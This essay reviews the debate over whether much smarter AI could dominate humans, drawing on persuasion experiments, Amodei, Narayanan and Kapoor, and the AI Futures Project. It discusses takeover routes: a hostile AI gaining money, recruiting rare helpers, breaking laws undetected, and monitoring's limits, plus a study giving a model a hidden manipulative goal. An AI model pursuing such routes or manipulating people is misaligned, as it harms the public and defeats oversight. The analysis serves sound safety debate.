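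Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that people can predict that a much more intelligent AI system would win against humans without knowing how it would do so. They compare this to an amateur playing a top chess program, who can't foresee its moves but can safely predict that it will win. The analogy assumes that skill leads to winning as reliably in the real world as in chess, which is the point in dispute.

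Speed and copying make the argument stronger. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei imagined millions of copies of a very able AI system, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. A million copies at 10 times human speed would do 10 million person-years of thinking in a year, though much of it might be duplicated.

A chain of likely premises can still have an uncertain conclusion. If the first premise has an 80 percent chance of being true, and each later one has an 80 percent chance given that the earlier ones are true, the chance that all three are true is only 51 percent (0.8³). But the second premise doesn't need all four conversions to work well, because money can buy technology and influence can bring in money.

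In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, but they think power comes from technology rather than from intelligence. Their reason is that people today can change the planet's climate with much the same brains as their distant ancestors, who could not. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore concentrate on preventing capable AI systems from acquiring power.

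*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that people needed intelligence to develop the technology. It accepts that the most powerful people aren't the most intelligent, but points out that they hire physicists. On this view, intelligence is necessary but not sufficient for power, and an AI system could make up for what it lacks by hiring people and other AI systems.

### Money and force

Small forecasting advantages can earn a lot of money, but only until the opportunities run out, as the founder who reported making $2 million on Kalshi found. Another founder told Astral Codex Ten that an AI system was beating the stock market by 25 percent. The stock market is far larger than any prediction market, but it also gives people with good trading systems the most reason to copy and compete with each other.

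An AI system could also sell its work. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the price of a task tends to fall sharply once a machine can do it. If several companies offer equally able systems, competition will push the price toward the cost of running them. The profit goes to the system's owner, so the system gets money of its own only if people let it keep some or fail to notice it taking some.

There is much less evidence on domination by force. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and needs separate study. That is reasonable for an essay, but it means their case for calm doesn't cover the most direct route to domination. The AI Futures Project's reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, names AI companies, the government and the military as the three adopters that matter most. It mentions $800 million in contracts that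 the US Defense Department signed with four AI companies in 2025.

A program can't fire a missile unless somebody connects it to one, it breaks into the controls, or it persuades a person to act for it. Barak and Edelman think AI could help defend against break-ins, because people could use it to write far more software that is mathematically proven secure. *AI is Not Normal Technology* treats engineered diseases, which need no army, as a greater concern. A disease could kill a great many people without putting anyone in charge of the survivors, so this threat is stronger evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe than that it could dominate human institutions.

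### Can AI talk people into things?

Of the ways intelligence might turn into power, researchers have tested influence over people the most. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They complained that many tests only ask whether people changed their minds, which requires no sacrifice. Other tests ask people to give a £20 bonus to charity, which some would do anyway. Barak and Edelman were also skeptical, pointing out that being much cleverer than a dog doesn't help a person take a bone from it.

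Early experiments had mixed results. *The Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, a 2025 study of 900 people by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, compared GPT-4 with human debaters. According to *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), GPT-4 succeeded 64 percent of the time when it had personal information about the other person. But *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no consistent difference between AI and people across studies. It also found that conversations were more persuasive than single messages, which complicates some comparisons. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), for example, chatbots changed attitudes to immigration by 0.20 scale points, compared with 0.14 for human advocates, who appeared only in videos of a minute or less.

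In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), human persuaders had a much better chance against AI. Persuaders held live text conversations with strangers about British policy and tried to win them over to an assigned view. The best humans were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved people's agreement with the assigned view on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something unrelated. The AI figure is calculated from AI's reported lead over the other groups.

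| Persuader | Average shift in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 12.9 |

The coaching consisted of two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed the debaters what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards they made 54 percent more factual claims, but the gain in persuasiveness was small enough to be due to chance. Of the 275 people the researchers assessed individually in their first two experiments, none was reliably better than the AI.

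The AI seems to have won by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (with a margin of error of 1.7), and the number of factual claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89 percent of the variance in persuasiveness. Whether the claims were true made little difference, and people mostly couldn't tell.

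This advantage comes from speed rather than better arguments. That partly fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view, since they allowed for minor human limitations such as limited patience, and slow typing is arguably another. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* summarizes an earlier experiment with 76,977 people, which also found that prompts and later training increased persuasiveness far more than using a larger model did. But outside an experiment nobody has to slow the AI down, so it keeps its advantage.

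When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. If a campaign got a tenth of all voters to have one such conversation with an AI, average agreement would rise by about 1.3 points at first, and about 0.2 points of that would remain after some months. That could matter in a very close election, but rival campaigns can use the same AI, and few voters will chat with a campaign for 14 minutes without being paid.

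### From changing minds to changing behavior

The same research included a test with real money. People could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. Four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

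Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the larger of two experiments, talking to an AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The AI versions that changed people's opinions most were not the ones that got the most people to sign (the correlations were 0.05 and 0.18). The fact-heavy approach changed opinions most but was the least effective at getting signatures. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, so the AI mainly got them to act on views they already held.

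Advice from an AI system may not change people's decisions if it isn't meant to persuade them. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) told people that they might win £97 and asked how much of it they would give to a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with a chatbot first, some with another person and some with nobody. People rated the chatbot as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but those who talked to it planned to give £25.80 on average, compared with £30.40 for those who got no advice. The difference is small enough to be due to chance.

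The chatbot hadn't pushed its own view. When the researchers asked it directly how to split the £97 prize, it gave everything to charity all 20 times. The amounts it suggested in conversation averaged about £37, almost the same as human advisers suggested. The trust people had in this chatbot might be very useful to a system that was trying to steer them, but this experiment didn't test that.

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, gave a model a hidden goal. They ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the US and India, on public policy, finance and health. The model changed both beliefs and behavior, including decisions to commit money. Using more manipulative tactics didn't consistently make it more successful. The studies compared the model with one-sided information cards rather than human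 persuaders, so they can't show whether AI is better than people at changing beliefs and behavior.

None of these experiments tests the prediction as Narayanan and Kapoor worded it. Giving away part of a £1 bonus is a very small sacrifice, and signing a petition one supports isn't a sacrifice. Researchers also can't ethically talk people into serious harm, as Akbulut and colleagues point out, so a direct test may never be possible. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that the prediction is already failing and cites suicides linked to chatbot conversations. Those cases suggest that chatbots can contribute to serious harm, but they involve no comparison with a trained human manipulator.

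Average effects may also be the wrong measure, because a takeover might need only a few well-placed helpers. Suppose one person in 10,000 would agree to misuse their access to something important. A con artist who asks 1,000 people a year would find one about every ten years, while an AI system that asks 10 million people would find about 1,000. But almost 10 million people would refuse, and if even a few of them reported the request, the plan would no longer be secret.

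### Technology and the marginal returns to intelligence

Turning intelligence into new technology is probably the most important step in the argument, because a large enough lead in weapons or manufacturing could make up for a lack of money or allies. Economists ask how much more a farm would produce with one more worker and the same land. In his essay, Amodei similarly asks about the "marginal returns to intelligence", or how much extra intelligence helps when everything else stays the same.

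He lists five things that can hold back even a very intelligent mind. Experiments take time, because cells grow and machines run at their own speed. Some questions need data that nobody has yet. Some systems are too chaotic to predict. Laws and habits restrict what anyone may do with other people. And nothing can break the laws of physics.

Better judgment can reduce the number of experiments needed, but with diminishing returns. If each drug that a laboratory tests has a 1 percent chance of working, it will need 100 tests on average to find one that works. Doubling the chance to 2 percent saves 50 tests. Each further doubling saves half as many as the one before, and going from 50 percent to certainty saves only one. Even a chemist who always picked the right drug would have to test it to convince anyone else, so if that test takes three years, the project takes at least three years.

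Amodei's essay discusses the limits to intelligence, but he still expects AI to achieve 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. He thinks factors other than intelligence will seriously limit progress at first, but that AI will gradually get around many of them.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to unfold over decades. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers couldn't let them learn from crashes. Much of what organizations know is also not written down. Factories took nearly 40 years to get much benefit from electricity because owners first had to redesign them.

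The AI Futures Project answers that the long wait for self-driving cars shows how much practice current AI needs, not how much every mind needs, since a teenager learns to drive in a few months. It sees no reason why AI couldn't eventually learn as efficiently as people do, or more so. It also thinks the most aggressive users set the pace of adoption. Hospitals were slow to buy official AI tools, but a survey it cites found that 76 percent of doctors were already using ChatGPT in clinical decisions.

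Some of these limits protect institutions better than others. Laws and approval procedures slow down a drug company, but they won't slow down an AI system that is willing to break them and can avoid getting caught. Amodei notes this, and says his essay is about AI systems that wouldn't want to break them. A hostile system would still have to wait for its experiments to finish, obtain materials and build things. All of this takes time and is hard to hide, but the delay helps institutions only if somebody is watching for this activity.

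### Chimpanzees and conquistadors

Human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzee brains and work in much the same way, yet people decide whether chimpanzees survive. Many writers on AI conclude that a system whose intelligence exceeded ours by as much as ours exceeds that of chimpanzees would have similar power over us.

Barak and Edelman think culture explains more of the gap between people and chimpanzees than individual intelligence does. Chimpanzees pass on little of what they learn, while people share knowledge through language, printing and the internet. Newton may have been no cleverer than Archimedes, but he achieved more because he could build on more earlier work. Since the scientific revolution, the world economy has grown about 10,000-fold with no improvement in human brains. Barak and Edelman compare this to computing, where a machine that passes a threshold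 can in principle run any program, and after that only its speed and memory matter. If people have passed a similar threshold, AI systems might outpace us without ever being as far beyond us as we are beyond chimpanzees.

The cultural explanation weakens the analogy but is only partly reassuring. Something about human brains made that culture possible, and no amount of teaching gives it to chimpanzees. AI systems also start with much of human culture because they learn from what people have written, and copies can share new skills faster than people can. But people build AI systems and can study, test and switch them off, which chimpanzees could never do with humans. An AI system would also face organized societies with their own libraries and machines, rather than a single human brain.

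Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, argued in his 2020 essay *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* that a small group with a modest advantage can defeat far larger societies. Epidemics and the Spaniards' many local allies make the conquests of the Aztecs and the Incas harder to use as evidence for this. Kokotajlo's third case is Afonso de Albuquerque, who captured several of the most important ports on the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1507 and 1515. Epidemics do not complicate this case, because the region already had the diseases Europeans carried.

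The Portuguese had better warships and guns, experience of war at sea, and rivalries between local rulers to exploit. Nothing suggests that they were more intelligent than their opponents. The case supports the claim that a small force can turn an advantage into power, but the advantage was in weapons and organization, and an AI system would first have to get something equivalent. These victories were also chosen because they are famous, and even Albuquerque failed to take Aden in 1513. A list of every small expedition that attacked a larger society would include many that are now mostly forgotten.

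Divided opponents made all three conquests easier. For an AI system, the equivalent would be companies or countries that each think they can use it against the others. Some people might help it knowingly, and many more could help without realizing what their help was for.

### What would a ceiling on forecasting show?

Forecasting has become a test case for how far AI can surpass people across skills. Alexander suggested on Astral Codex Ten that if AI forecasters level off near the best humans, there may be something special about the human level, and Narayanan and Kapoor may also be right about persuasion and research. If AI forecasters go far beyond that level, he thinks we should expect AI to do the same in other skills.

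Reeves rejects half of this in *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*. He expects AI to become only slightly better than people at forecasting, but thinks this would be little evidence about anything else. No AI system will ever be better than a four-year-old at Candy Land, a children's board game that involves no skill, but nobody would conclude from this that AI is harmless. He thinks forecasting is the unusual case, and that mathematics and programming are better guides to AI's future. He is more willing to accept persuasion as a test.

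If AI forecasters leveled off near the human level, that would be only weak evidence that people are near the limit in most fields, because forecasting may have a low ceiling of its own. Going far beyond people would be stronger evidence against that view. In a hypothetical example, the view starts with a 30 percent chance of being right. AI forecasters have an 80 percent chance of leveling off near the human level if it is right, and a 60 percent chance if it is wrong. Seeing them level off would raise the 30 percent to only 36 percent, while seeing them go far beyond people would lower it to 18 percent.

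Recent results fit Reeves's view that each field has its own ceiling. AI systems have solved mathematical problems that people had worked on for years, and they write more persuasively than champion debaters when they can write at full speed. But in forecasting, they only about match the best human forecasters.

A low ceiling on forecasting would still limit long-term plans that depend on predicting what other people will do, though less so if an AI system could create its own opportunities. Alexander argues in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that a better forecaster would probably also be better at designing policies and at noticing dangers nobody thought to ask about, and that these skills would multiply one another's value.

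### Institutions with AI of their own

Because institutions will use AI too, Barak and Edelman think the real contest would be between AI systems that pursue long-term plans and people who use AI tools for short-term work such as engineering, defense against hacking and research, not between AI and unaided humans, as is usually assumed. They expect superior intelligence to help little with long-term strategy, so they think the people would hold their own.

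Narayanan and Kapoor say there is no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who work with AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that this claim is true by definition, because any improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in the team of people and AI. The claim therefore doesn't show that the people in the team contribute anything.

Chess suggests that the advantage of pairing people with AI may not last. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, the world champion Garry Kasparov promoted a form of the game in which people and computers play as teams, and for years these teams beat the best computers. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the human partner had become useless by about 2013. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this about chess but attribute it to the game's demand for fast calculation.

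The broadest evidence on teams of people and AI comes from a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone. On average, the teams did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone. Adding AI helped when the person was better at the task, but adding a person hurt when the AI was better. Teams did worst on decisions and better on creating things such as text. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, when AI systems were much weaker than today's, and AI is now the stronger partner in more and more tasks.

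A team can easily do worse than its better member. Suppose an AI system answers 90 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly, a person answers 70 percent correctly, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 34 percent of questions, and the AI will be right in about four fifths of those disagreements. If they settle each disagreement by tossing a coin, the team will be right only 80 percent of the time. The team can beat the AI only if the person can tell when to overrule it. If the person overrules the AI in three quarters of the disagreements where it is wrong, and in a tenth of those where it is right, the team will be right about 93 percent of the time.

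The coached debaters are a more recent example. They could study everything the AI had written and still didn't catch up with it. They weren't working with an AI, and copying and pasting was disabled so that nobody could use one. A debater who could send AI-written text would presumably have done about as well as the AI, but might not have contributed much.

Access to good advice also doesn't mean people will follow it. Alexander asked two AI forecasters about a US–China treaty to slow down AI, which his movement was spending heavily to bring about. One gave it a 1 percent chance and the other 2.2 percent. He decided the question was probably outside what they were good at, and admitted that he was rejecting them the first time they seriously challenged his views. A government with the best AI adviser in the world may also reject advice that challenges its views, and it may sometimes be right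 to do so.

If an institution needs a very capable AI system to defend itself against another one, its safety also depends on whether it can trust its own system. Narayanan and Kapoor want to rely on ordinary security methods, such as giving each system only the access it needs, monitoring what it does, and using simpler, more reliable systems to check more capable ones. The AI Futures Project agrees that these methods are valuable while AI is close to the human level. Beyond that level, it compares using them to protecting a spy agency with good passwords. The CIA has excellent computer security but still has to worry about whether its employees work for Russia.

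People with AI could dominate people without it, even if the AI is trustworthy and has no goals of its own. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that persuasive AI could strengthen whoever can afford the best systems, or the companies that build them and decide which positions they will argue for. If persuasive AI becomes cheap enough, it might instead help small charities compete with rich ones.

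### Where the two sides stand now

The two sides have moved closer on how much AI will matter. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They still think the speed of human and organizational change will limit AI's effects more than its capabilities will. They criticize AI company leaders for assuming that superintelligence will overcome these limits, and say that some of the industry's harshest critics make the same assumption.

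However, they no longer treat the limits as fixed. If AI finds new drugs quickly but clinical trials still take years, they want to ask how trials could go faster. That seems right for medicine, but it makes slow institutions a less dependable brake on AI, since people will have good reasons to remove the delays. Kapoor and colleagues put more weight on resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks and accidents, and call it the most neglected defense.

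Most of these limits don't apply to the AI Futures Project's main argument. The group expects AI systems to take over AI research within 2 to 10 years and improve themselves so much that today's estimates of what they can't do will no longer matter. This would happen inside AI companies, which face little regulation and already use their own newest models. The companies wouldn't have to wait for hospitals or factories to change, but they would still need computer chips and time for experiments.

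Kapoor and colleagues take that possibility seriously, but they see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose answers a computer can check, where AI is improving very fast, and open-ended tasks. In their first test of whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. The researchers plan to repeat the test regularly with newer models.
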